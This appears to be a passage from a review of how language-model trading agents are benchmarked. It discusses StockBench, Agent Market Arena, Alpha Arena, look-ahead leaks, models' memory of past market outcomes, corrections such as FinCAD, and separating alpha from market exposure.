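In both versions of the StockBench paper, the abstract says that most models struggle to beat buy-and-hold, but the results section says that most beat it. The results table, which is the same in both versions, supports the results section. Eight of the 13 models earned more than buy-and-hold, and all 13 had smaller drawdowns. Ren and colleagues mistakenly write that the conclusion reversed between versions, with most models failing to beat buy-and-hold in the first and most beating it in the second.

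Neither advantage is strong evidence of skill. Kimi K2's lead of 1.5 points is based on the average of three runs, whose returns had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the standard error of that average is about 1.0 point. The smaller drawdowns may come from holding cash, since the agents started with only cash while the baseline owned shares from the first day. An investor who put 80% of the money into the baseline portfolio and kept the rest in cash would have had a drawdown of about 12%, close to the best models'.

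The test period mattered even more. When Chen and colleagues tested some of the models on January to April 2025, when the market fell, all of them did worse than buy-and-hold. From May to August, when the market rose, most beat buy-and-hold, and GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first. These results are hard to reconcile with the study's claim that agents manage losses well in falling markets.

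The choice of shares also made a difference. Kimi K2 lost 4.6% with a list of five shares, gained 3.2% with ten, gained 1.9% with 20 and lost 0.5% with 30. Both models in this experiment did worst with only five shares, although Chen and colleagues conclude that agents find longer lists harder. The comparison doesn't show what buy-and-hold earned on each list, so the differences may only reflect which companies were included.

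### Two decades instead of a few months

InvestorBench, an earlier backtest of 13 models, covers several kinds of assets. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that InvestorBench's agents also struggled to beat buy-and-hold. Chen and colleagues criticize InvestorBench for having agents trade mainly one share at a time, on data that ends in 2021. Current models were probably trained on a lot of text about what happened to those shares.

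Studies of individual trading agents have often reported much better results. Ren and colleagues cite a review in which agents beat their strongest baselines by 15% to 30% in annualized return, but each did so over a single short period with arbitrarily chosen dates.

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, tested whether such advantages last. Their framework, FINSABER, covers 20 years and more than 100 shares, while earlier studies typically used three to eight shares over a few months. It also avoids survivorship bias, which arises when researchers choose companies that are still prominent today. A test that starts in 2006 but includes only banks that still exist in 2026 leaves out Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in 2008, so buying bank shares looks safer than it was.

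Over this longer and wider test, the reported advantages largely disappeared. According to Ren and colleagues, the strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell. The models' training data covered much of this history, which should have helped them if it had any effect, so the negative result is fairly convincing for the strategies tested. Stronger models might do better than the older ones used here, but that claim should be backed by tests over a comparable range of years and companies.

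### Live tests with simulated money

Ren and colleagues report that only one of the nine models in DeepFund made money over 24 live trading days. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 6.9% over the same days. If success means making money, an agent that lost 3% would count as a failure, although it lost less than half as much as the index. But an agent that never traded would have done at least as well as eight of the nine models. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also points out that DeepFund covered only five shares, with each agent making just 24 decisions per share.

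*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 days in two markets, one of 15 American shares and one of ten contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market. Agents chose what percentage of their money to put into each asset or keep in cash, which makes it easier to spread risk than trading a single share does. They could not sell short (bet on a fall in price).

The models had distinct and fairly stable styles, but those styles did not suit both markets. Ren and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares but lost more than 30% on Polymarket by overreacting. Averaging the two markets into a single ranking would hide this difference.

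AI-Trader, another live benchmark, found that generally capable models were not necessarily good traders. Ren and colleagues report that risk control made performance hold up across markets.

### Profitable agents in Agent Market Arena

Qian and colleagues report more favourable results from Agent Market Arena, which tested four agent designs with five models each. Every combination traded Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ethereum from 1 August to 30 September 2025. Once a day, the agent chose to buy, sell or hold each asset. Its return for the day was:

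return = w × (change in price / previous price)

Here w is 1 for "buy", −1 for "sell" and 0 for "hold". "Sell" is therefore a bet that the price will fall. Qian and colleagues describe "hold" as keeping the current position, but in the formula it means having no position, as in *Herculean*.

The paper concludes that agents can trade profitably and consistently beat buy-and-hold. Its results support the claim about profit, but not the claim about consistently beating buy-and-hold. Of the 80 combinations of agent, model and asset, 35 made money and 23 beat buy-and-hold.

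| Asset | Buy-and-hold return | Best agent's return | Combinations that beat buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 46.9% | 40.8% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 23.7% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | 0.7% | 5.0% | 2 of 20 |
| Ethereum | 18.6% | 39.7% | 5 of 20 |

Some of the results are good. The InvestorAgent design made money trading Tesla with all five models. With GPT-4.1, it earned slightly less than buy-and-hold but had a smaller drawdown (4.4% against 6.3%) and a higher Sharpe ratio (6.47 against 6.00). DeepFundAgent made money trading BioMarin with four of the five models while its share price fell.

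Another highlighted result is much weaker than it looks. DeepFundAgent with GPT-4.1 had a Sharpe ratio of 2.45 on Bitcoin, which Qian and colleagues take as evidence that its memory helps it adapt to a volatile market. But the agent earned only 0.44% in two months, with no drawdown and an annualized volatility of 1.08%. One profitable day and 41 days of "hold" would produce almost exactly these figures.

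The other main finding is that agent design matters more than the model. On Tesla, average returns ranged from −29% to 25% across the four designs, but only from −10% to 3% across the five models. Part of the evidence is suspect, however, because HedgeFundAgent's returns, volatility and drawdowns were identical for all five models on every asset. Qian and colleagues say its many sub-agents smooth out differences between models, but such an exact match suggests that the choice of model had no effect on its trades.

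In other designs, the choice of model could greatly affect returns. TradeAgent lost 38.7% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, although GPT-4.1 was the best model for InvestorAgent. HedgeFundAgent had the lowest average return on Tesla and Bitcoin and the highest on BioMarin and Ethereum. The designs took different positions, but two months of trading four assets is too little to show that any of them is better.

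### Alpha Arena and real money

The research firm Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, in which models trade with real money. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model in the first season received $10,000 and numerical market data, but no news. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on the rise or fall of a cryptocurrency without owning it.

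The season ran for 17 days from 18 October 2025. The table shows the closing balances that Nof1's founder published, as listed in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −57.9% |
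| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% |

The six accounts together lost about 30% of their money. The exact figures are uncertain, since Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%.

Leverage helps explain losses this large in 17 days, because it let the models take positions larger than the money in their accounts. With tenfold leverage, $10,000 controls a position of $100,000, so a 5% move in the wrong direction costs $5,000, half the account. Without leverage, the same move would cost $500. A ranking of leveraged accounts over a few weeks therefore depends heavily on how much each model borrowed and whether a few price moves were in its favour. Models don't always borrow when they can, though. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), agents could hold positions worth up to twice their capital, but none borrowed.

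Season 1.5 moved to American shares. Eight models traded from 20 November to 3 December 2025, according to *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*. The results come from AIgazine, a news site that relied partly on a social media post, so they are less certain. Grok 4.20 was the only model to make money overall, with a combined return of 10% to 12%, and it took four of the top six places under different sets of instructions. Its best account finished with $14,673.

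Nof1 put in $320,000 in total, or $10,000 for each of 32 accounts. The best of 32 accounts will usually look impressive even if skill played no part in the results. If the accounts' returns were independent and due only to chance, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10%, the best account would be expected to gain about 20%.

Four high places for one model are stronger evidence than one, but less than four times as strong, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) cites a finding that ten such agents have the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. If the errors of every pair of agents have the same correlation r, n agents are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so the finding implies that r is about 0.68. If the same correlation held for Grok's four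 accounts, their results would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported in May that Nof1 was preparing a second season in which models could search the web, use more data and take several steps before trading. Nof1's founder said that simply giving a language model money to trade was "not a thing yet".

### Live days and replayed days

A live test largely avoids look-ahead, but researchers can't rerun the same days without the news to see whether it helped an agent. Chen and colleagues could do this in StockBench because it is a backtest. Kimi K2's return fell from 1.9% to 1.4% without news and to 0.6% when they also removed the company figures. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but researchers could repeat the backtest until it was clear whether the news and figures helped.

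Live tests are also slow to produce evidence. The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√T, where T is the length of the test in years. Over 50 trading days, it is about 2.2, so an agent with a true ratio of 1, a good long-term result, could easily appear to be losing money. A test would have to run for about four years to put a ratio of 1 two standard errors above zero, and by then the model would be obsolete. In NextFund, a live benchmark that Ren and colleagues review, the models' ranking changed from quarter to quarter.

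A backtest can cover decades of trading in a few days, but the model may remember what happened in those decades. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5, without a search tool, correctly described how Apple's share price moved in 2021. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after the training cutoff. StockBench avoided this problem by using months after its models' cutoffs, but models released in late 2026 have probably trained on text about those months. Chen and colleagues plan to keep moving the test period forward. This keeps the data recent, but scores from different periods are hard to compare, as the contrast between early and mid-2025 shows.

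*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) instead masks the data so that researchers can reuse a period without the model recognizing it. The masking also changed how the models traded. An agent that can't tell which company it is buying can't use what it legitimately knows about that company, so a masked test measures a somewhat different ability.

Live data can be out of date. Qian and colleagues had two reviewers check a sample of Agent Market Arena's daily news summaries. Most of the problems with dates they found came from current links to articles whose content was a day or two old. An agent that buys on such news may be reacting to information already reflected in the price.

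The two kinds of test are most useful together. A backtest can show how an agent behaves in a crash, which a two-month live test will probably not include. A live test can show whether the agent still gets good results when its model can't have seen the outcomes in training. Agreement between the two would be much better evidence than a high score on either alone.

### What the simulations leave out

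Many studies of trading agents don't fully describe how their simulated trades work. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) covers 80 systems that researchers had tested in backtests, simulations or live markets. Only 47 of the 80 studies reported explicit transaction costs, and 47 explained how orders were carried out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that StockBench leaves out trading costs and limits on how much an agent can buy at the quoted price.

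*How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) points out that there is little reason to expect these omissions to help every agent equally. Suppose one agent earns 6% before costs by trading ten times the value of its portfolio, while another earns 5% by trading that value only once. If trading costs 0.2% of the amount traded, the first earns 4% after costs and the second 4.8%, which reverses their ranking.

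*PredictionMarketBench* (2026) shows how much the amount of trading can affect an agent's results. It replays prediction markets and records how many of an agent's orders are filled. An agent built on GPT-4.1 nano, a small and now old model, lost $110.62 over four markets, while an agent that traded at random lost $5.13. The GPT-4.1 nano agent lost more because it traded 2,077 contracts, 25 times as many as the random agent's 83. Per contract, it lost about 5 cents and the random agent about 6. A simple rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average gained $66.68, but nearly all of that came from a single Bitcoin market.

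Simulations can also leave out the costs of selling short. A short seller usually borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. She pays the lender a fee and may have to return the share at a bad moment. Agent Market Arena's formula includes neither this fee nor any cost of trading. An agent that switched between "buy" and "sell" every day would trade twice the value of its account each time. If each trade cost 0.1% of the value traded, the agent would lose about 8.4% of the account to trading costs over 42 days. LiveTradeBench avoids the problem by prohibiting short sales, but this means that an agent that correctly expects every share to fall can do no better than hold cash.

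Yu and colleagues leave the spread out of their calculation, though even small investors pay it, and assume that their agents' trades are too small to move prices. That assumption is reasonable for a few thousand dollars of Nvidia shares but less so for larger amounts. If an agent expects a share to rise by 0.5%, a $10,000 purchase should earn about $50. A $10 million purchase that pushed up the price by 0.5% would earn nothing. A strategy's capacity is the amount of money it can handle before its own trades use up the profit, and no arena with $10,000 accounts can measure it. Alpha Arena's real trades do include the fees and prices that a small investor would face.

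Other agents may also be trading on the same signal. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a system in which 3,505 accounts, all run by the same model, traded the same 12 cryptocurrency tokens with real money for 21 days. If a headline leads thousands of such agents to buy at once, the first may get a good price, but the rest will pay more. Ren and colleagues report that the returns predictable from headlines shrank as the use of language models spread, which is some evidence that such signals fade. In LiveTradeBench, by contrast, all 21 models could buy the same share on the same day without affecting the price any of them paid.

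## When a test lets the model know the future

Look-ahead can come from a backtest's data or from the model's training. Leaks through the data are older than language models, and a researcher can fix them by correcting the data or the code. Leaks through training are harder to fix because the model may recall an outcome even if every input is dated correctly.

### A headline five minutes after the close

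American stock exchanges close at 16:00 New York time, and companies often announce results soon afterwards. Suppose a share closes at $100, the company reports unexpectedly high profits at 16:05, and the share opens the next morning at $104 and closes at $103.90. Someone who reads the news and buys at the open has lost 10 cents by the close. But backtests often match headlines to prices by calendar date, which pairs the 16:05 headline with the 16:00 close that day. The simulated agent then buys at $100, five minutes before the news comes out, and gains $3.90.

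*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* measures this effect with real headlines from 2026. A simple rule bought a stock for one day after a headline said the company had beaten estimates or raised its outlook, and shorted it after a miss or a cut. The rule earned an average of 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade when headlines were matched by date and trades ran from close to close. It lost an average of 6.7 basis points per trade when headlines were matched by publication time and trades started at the next open.

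The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on these headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points when matched by date, but lost an average of 8.3 when matched by publication time. If each headline led to one trade, those matched by date would have earned about 18,300 basis points in total. All 444 trades together earned only about 14,200, so the trades on the other headlines must have lost money overall.

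*When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five such errors by introducing them one at a time. The backtest without errors used only data available by a day's close, bought the top-ranked tenth of shares at the next open, and deducted trading costs. It covered large American and Chinese companies from 2016 to 2024. The forecasts came from statistical models and neural networks that used only prices and trading volumes. The table shows how much each error changed the Sharpe ratio of two of these models on American shares, with forecasts five days ahead. Without errors, the ratios were 0.68 for ridge regression, a simple linear model, and −0.20 for a Transformer, a type of neural network.

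| Error | What it lets the backtest do | Ridge regression | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving averages centred on the decision day | Use prices from later days | +19.43 | +9.19 |
| Trading at the open on the full day's data | Use that day's high, low, close and volume before they exist | +21.65 | +6.09 |
| Scaling inputs over the whole period | Use the typical size of later values | 0.00 | +0.38 |
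| Linking companies by past and future returns | Use later correlations | −0.05 | +0.26 |
| Trading at the close on data that includes that close | Place an order with no time to do so | −0.03 | +0.41 |

The first two errors produce Sharpe ratios so high that an experienced reader should notice the errors. The other three usually had little effect but could change a ranking. For example, trading at the same close raised one model's Sharpe ratio on Chinese shares from 0.93 to 1.41.

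The small effect of trading at the same close is consistent with the headline example because the timing differs. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the data and the price came from the same moment, whereas the headline came out after the price was set and contained news that would move it.

Researchers usually guard against look-ahead by developing a strategy on earlier data and testing it on later data. Xia and colleagues found such a split reported for 50 of the 80 trading systems they reviewed. All five errors in the table can still occur with this split. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the 14 studies it checked gave a full account of when each input became available and when the trades took place.

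A more direct check is to replace everything after a chosen day with random prices and headlines. If the agent's prompts up to that day change at all, the future is leaking into them. The chosen day has to be a day when the agent makes a decision, because a leak that lasts one evening won't show up on other days. With days chosen this way, the check in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* caught all 48 planted leaks.

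### What models remember

The simplest test for memory is to ask a model for a past figure without giving it any data. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) did this with GPT-4o, whose training cutoff was October 2023. For dates before the cutoff, the model gave some closing levels of the S&P 500 exactly and unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. The paper found no recall for dates after the cutoff.

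They also told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction made no difference. For quarters after the model's real cutoff, its accuracy fell to 40%. That figure is imprecise because it covers fewer than ten quarters, but the drop is too large for chance to explain.

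Newer models also remember share prices. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between the model's answers and the actual moves was 0.69. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Asking a model what it knows doesn't reliably reveal whether it already knows the outcomes in a test. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on dated economic figures, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. GPT-5 chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing, but it claimed to know only 38% of the answers. When it said it didn't know, it was still right 61% of the time. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave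 the correct figure of $55.51. Telling it to answer as if on an earlier date cut its claims of knowledge from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy, which went from 76% to 75%, so in a backtest those answers would have looked like excellent forecasts.

A model's memory of later events can affect its judgement even if it doesn't recall a specific figure. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of an article on housing from 2007. A reader at the time might have called it optimistic, but a model trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis may call it negative. Extracting a revenue figure from an old filing is much safer, because the correct answer doesn't depend on what happened next.

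### Does memory change the forecasts?

A model may remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test for this. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Lookahead propensity, or LAP, is the probability that it gives a direction:

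LAP = P(up) + P(down)

In July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company and that date, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999. If a backtest included the loan headline, the model's forecast would therefore reveal little about how well it interprets news.

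The researchers then had the model classify headlines and tested whether its forecasts were better where LAP was higher. In simplified form, they estimated:

next-day return = a + b × forecast + c × LAP + d × (forecast × LAP)

The estimate of d was positive, so the forecasts predicted returns better for the companies and dates that the model seems to remember. On average, a one-step improvement in the forecast, such as from neutral to good, went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP added 0.067 percentage points to that effect, or about a third. For forecasts of companies' investment spending from earnings calls, the same increase in LAP strengthened the effect by about 12%.

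After the cutoff, d was no longer statistically significant. Gao and colleagues take this as further evidence of memory, but LAP was almost always near zero by then, so the test could hardly have detected an effect. LAP also measures whether the model commits to an answer, regardless of whether the answer is right. In Qian and colleagues' test, the same model kept claiming to know facts for almost two years after its accuracy had fallen to chance. But Gao and colleagues also show that the direction the model recalled when given no headline predicted returns, so at least some of what LAP measures is real memory.

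*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) changed the date instead. Fifteen models proposed trades based on monthly snapshots of American economic data, which contained the figures available at the time. Each snapshot came in four versions: one with the date and other identifying context, one with only the date, one with neither, and one with a date 66 months off. Jia measured how much more often a model expected prices to fall in 11 crisis months, such as September 2008, than in 36 calm ones.

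Adding the date made all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025 significantly more pessimistic about the crisis months. It should have made no difference if they used only the economic data. When the dates were false, Claude Haiku 4.5's pessimism followed the false date much more closely than the true one, by 49.5 percentage points. It was responding to what it knew about the period the date named, even when the data came from another period. Jia turned off web search for these tests, but several providers now switch it on by default, which would also leak future information through the data.

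### Finding where a model's memory ends

Jia also estimated each model's actual cutoff, the last month for which it recalled outcomes to a meaningful degree. Of the seven models with both a measurable cutoff and an official one, five had an actual cutoff three to eight months before the official date, one in the same month, and one a month later. One likely reason for the early cutoffs is that people keep writing about a month for years afterwards, so training data contains relatively little about the final months before the official cutoff.

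The measured cutoff also depends on the questions. In Jia's test, Llama 3.1 70B's recall lasted until its official cutoff of December 2023. When Qian and colleagues asked for specific values, the closely related Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance after mid-2021. A researcher who relied on the second result could start a backtest in 2022, even though the model may still recall which way the market moved then. Official cutoffs are usually the safer choice, but some developers don't publish one, so researchers have to measure it.

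### Why a fall after the cutoff isn't proof

If memory inflates a backtest, performance should fall once the agent trades in months after its model's training cutoff. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five agent designs, all using GPT-4o, on the companies in the NASDAQ-100 index. It compared their results in the middle two quarters of 2021, before the cutoff, with those in the last two quarters of 2024, after it. The market's return was similar in both periods, at 13.79% and 13.35%, but the agents' Sharpe ratios fell by between 51.48% and 62.23%, and their total returns by between 50.18% and 71.85%.

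Two periods with similar market returns may still differ in which shares led the market and how long trends lasted. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) shows how much these differences can matter. It compares trading in five large technology companies over six months of 2021 and six months of 2024, and includes simple rules that use no information about the future. The table shows each strategy's lead over buy-and-hold, in percentage points.

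| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.73 | −1.04 | −21.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.81 | −3.42 | −17.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.27 | +4.02 | −15.25 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.62 | −15.40 | −10.78 |
| Random positions | −13.89 | −24.19 | −10.30 |
| Follow moving averages | −27.78 | −17.84 | +9.94 |

Between the two periods, the result for random positions fell by about ten points, and the result for a moving-average rule rose by about ten. The language models' results fell further than those of any simple rule, which is some evidence of memory, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how large the effect of memory was.

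Benhenda also tested three commercial models with a cutoff of January 2020, so both periods were new to them. Their lead over buy-and-hold changed by at most 1.3 points between the periods. The smallest model's returns were nearly the same as buy-and-hold's in both periods, so its small change is unsurprising. The largest beat buy-and-hold by 6.02 points in 2021 and 7.32 in 2024, which is better evidence that a model can do well without having been trained on the outcome.

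A fall could also be due to chance. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√T, where T is the number of years of trading. For half a year, that is about 1.4, and the standard error of the difference between two such ratios is about 2. A fall from 2 to 1 would be well within that range. The performance of all five agents in *Profit Mirage* declined, but they used the same model in the same two periods, so they aren't five independent tests.

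Li and colleagues also removed important events from the agents' inputs, replaced price histories and altered financial indicators, yet between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. This shows that the predictions often depended little on the inputs, but not that the agents were using memory, since an agent that always said "buy" would keep the same prediction too.

A better design is to compare models with different cutoffs over the same dates, and so under the same market conditions. Izadyar's study of exchange rates used GPT-3.5, with a cutoff of September 2021, and GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023. If memory had driven the results, GPT-3.5 should have fallen behind GPT-4o between those two dates, but its relative performance did not change significantly.

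### When memory matters less

Izadyar made three further checks. He asked GPT-4o to guess the year of each economic release from the undated figures the models had received, and it was right only 5.6% of the time. It also showed no memory of how economic indicators had related to later currency returns. Finally, he built a portfolio from what the model could recall about past currency returns, and its results were unrelated to his strategy's. Failing to elicit a memory doesn't prove that it is absent, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out. Still, the results of four different checks were consistent, so memory is unlikely to explain most of his result.

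Jia found that two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, could recall outcomes up to a clear cutoff but did not become more pessimistic when given a crisis date. But both are older models, and every 2026 model in the test did respond to the dates.

Memory also seems to matter less for some kinds of news. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) used headlines to forecast share returns and found that a model trained only on text from before each forecast did as well as an ordinary Llama model. *DatedGPT* (2026) reports a similar comparison on 61,290 headlines. For a date-limited model with four billion parameters, a one-standard-deviation increase in the forecast went with a next-day return 29.6 basis points higher. The figure was 35.3 for the larger Llama-2-7B and 26.9 for the similarly sized Gemma-3-4B.

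These results are compatible with the large falls reported in *Profit Mirage*. Much of a headline's effect on the next day's price follows from its content, and models are less likely to remember how an ordinary company's shares moved on a single day. But an agent that holds shares in famous technology companies for months can benefit from remembering only that those companies did well.

Hiding company names improved GPT-3.5's results in the study described earlier, but the model may still have had useful memories. If memory adds two percentage points to a strategy's return and distraction by the names takes away three, hiding the names removes both effects and raises the return by one point, even though the original result included two points of look-ahead.

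### Hiding names and dates

Hiding names and dates works only if the model can't infer them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o earnings calls with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. It identified the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and gave the right quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's. It also recognized a call from Ethan Allen, a furniture company much less famous than those three, from a passage about production delays, a large order and its design centres.

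Hiding only the date can also leave most of the problem in place. In *HindsightBench*, the date and other identifying context together increased GPT-5.4-mini's extra pessimism about crisis months by 33.8 percentage points, of which the context accounted for 19.4. For most of the other models, the context had no significant effect once they had the date, so researchers need to check each model separately.

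### Models trained only on earlier text

A model trained only on text from before the test period can't have learned what happened during that period, provided the documents are dated correctly. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a series of such models that can follow instructions. The earliest uses only text available by 1999, which leaves more than 20 years of later events to test it on.

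Most date-limited models are small. Qian and colleagues tested several with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters on dated financial facts, and the models scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs. They had apparently learned very few of the earlier facts. If a strategy fails with such a model, the cause may be the model's weakness rather than the loss of hindsight. A success is more informative, since the model had neither hindsight nor much general ability. Larger date-limited models exist, such as the commercial ones in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, but a customer has to trust the seller's account of the training data or test the models for knowledge of events after their cutoffs.

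### Correcting the model as it answers

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, propose FinCAD, which tries to subtract memory while the model is generating its answer. The model receives two prompts. One contains the financial data and asks for a decision. The other has no data and encourages the model to recall what happened. For each possible next word, FinCAD combines the scores that the model assigns under the two prompts:

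adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose the model gives "buy" a score of 2 and "sell" a score of 1 when it sees the data, a 73% probability of buying. From memory alone, it gives "buy" 3 and "sell" 0. If α is 0.5, the adjusted score for "buy" is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and for "sell" it is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. The probability of buying falls to 50%. FinCAD increases α when the model is unusually confident about a company on a particular date. If the model is always confident about Nvidia, this may be a general opinion, which FinCAD is designed to preserve.

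The researchers tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on five very large companies. The effect varied widely. The largest reduction in a model's average return for 2010 to 2020 was 67.1%. A lower return could also mean the method had damaged the model's reasoning. But the three larger models' average Sharpe ratios in 2025, after their cutoffs, changed by no more than 0.10, which suggests that any damage was small.

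FinCAD also made rankings from old data match recent rankings slightly better. Across 11 models, the rank correlation between results for 2010 to 2020 and results for 2025 rose from 0.779 to 0.846. The correlation was already high, so in this test memory distorted the models' returns more than their order. FinCAD requires the model's internal scores for every possible word, which providers of closed models generally don't release, so it is mainly an option for open models.

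### Testing after the cutoff and trading live

Testing only on dates after the model's cutoff needs no special model or correction, but it leaves little data. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a stated cutoff of June 2026, so in early December only about five months were available for testing it. Researchers also have to record which version of the model they used. Xu and colleagues checked 16 studies and found that none documented the version and cutoff, or an equivalent safeguard, for every model and test period. Eleven disclosed nothing about the risk that a model might remember outcomes from the test period.

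Live trading avoids both kinds of leak, but only for the models that take part at the time. If researchers later run a newer model on the saved data, they are running a backtest, with the same risks as any other.

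## Separating skill from market exposure, timing and luck

Even without look-ahead, a backtest's return can have several causes. The market may have risen, the agent may have held more shares at the right time (market timing) or picked better shares (selection), or it may have been lucky. An investor can get the market's return cheaply from an index fund, so an agent is worth paying for only if it adds something beyond that.

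### Exposure, beta and alpha

Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. If the market rises by 1%, a portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to rise by 0.5%. In 2022, SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, lost 18.6%. An investor who put half her money in SPY and kept the rest in cash would have lost 9.3%, before interest. She would have beaten the market by 9.3 percentage points without any skill.

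A portfolio can also have exposure to a style, such as small or fast-growing companies. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, which presents a backtest called rta-bench-1, estimates both kinds of exposure with a regression on each agent's daily returns:

portfolio − T-bills = alpha + b₁ × (SPY − T-bills) + b₂ × (small companies − SPY) + b₃ × (Nasdaq 100 − SPY) + b₄ × (winners − losers) + error

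Each name stands for that day's return, and T-bills are short-term US government debt, the risk-free asset. b₁ is the market beta, b₂ measures exposure to small companies, and b₃ measures exposure to growth companies, which dominate the Nasdaq 100. b₄ measures exposure to momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well. Alpha is the average return that these four exposures don't explain. The error is the rest of each day's return, and it averages zero over time.

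Suppose SPY beats T-bills by 10 points in a year and the Nasdaq 100 beats SPY by 20. A portfolio with a market beta of 0.6, a growth exposure of 0.2 and no other exposures should beat T-bills by 6 + 4 = 10 points. If it beats them by 12, its alpha is 2 points.

An agent's market exposure also depends on which shares it can trade in the test. In FINSABER, the 20-year backtest described earlier, Li and colleagues found that agents had their highest betas when the shares available to them were recent winners.

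### 91 runs in three markets

In rta-bench-1, six models each manage $100,000 of simulated money. They can hold shares in up to ten of 56 large American companies, and they make trading decisions after every fifth market close. The prompt contains prices, technical indicators and up to three recent headlines for each company. Orders go through at the next day's opening price, with trading costs.

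The 91 runs cover a rising market (January to November 2026), a falling one (2022), and a crash with a quick recovery (2020). In 48 runs, the benchmark hid company names and dates. The table shows the average returns from those runs, in percent.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8 | −3.7 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3 | −8.4 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.3 | 16.9 |
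| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | 10.6 |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0 | −5.9 | 67.4 |
| SPY | 12.1 | −18.6 | 17.2 |
| All 56 shares, equal amounts | 11.4 | −12.4 | 40.1 |

All six models did much better than SPY in 2022, but on average they held only 44% of their money in shares. GPT-5.6 Luna lost only 3.7%, yet its alpha was −3.0% a year. With a beta of 0.29 and little exposure to growth companies, which fell sharply that year, it should have lost less.

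None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. Exposures accounted for a median 78% of the return. This share is the size of the exposures' contribution divided by the combined size of all contributions, ignoring plus and minus signs. For example, if exposures add 7 percentage points and alpha subtracts 2, the total return is 5 points and the exposures' share is 7/9, or 78%.

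Showing the agents real names and dates raised their average beta by 0.21 and their average return by 1.3 points. The number of significant alphas didn't increase, so the agents seem mainly to have taken on more market exposure.

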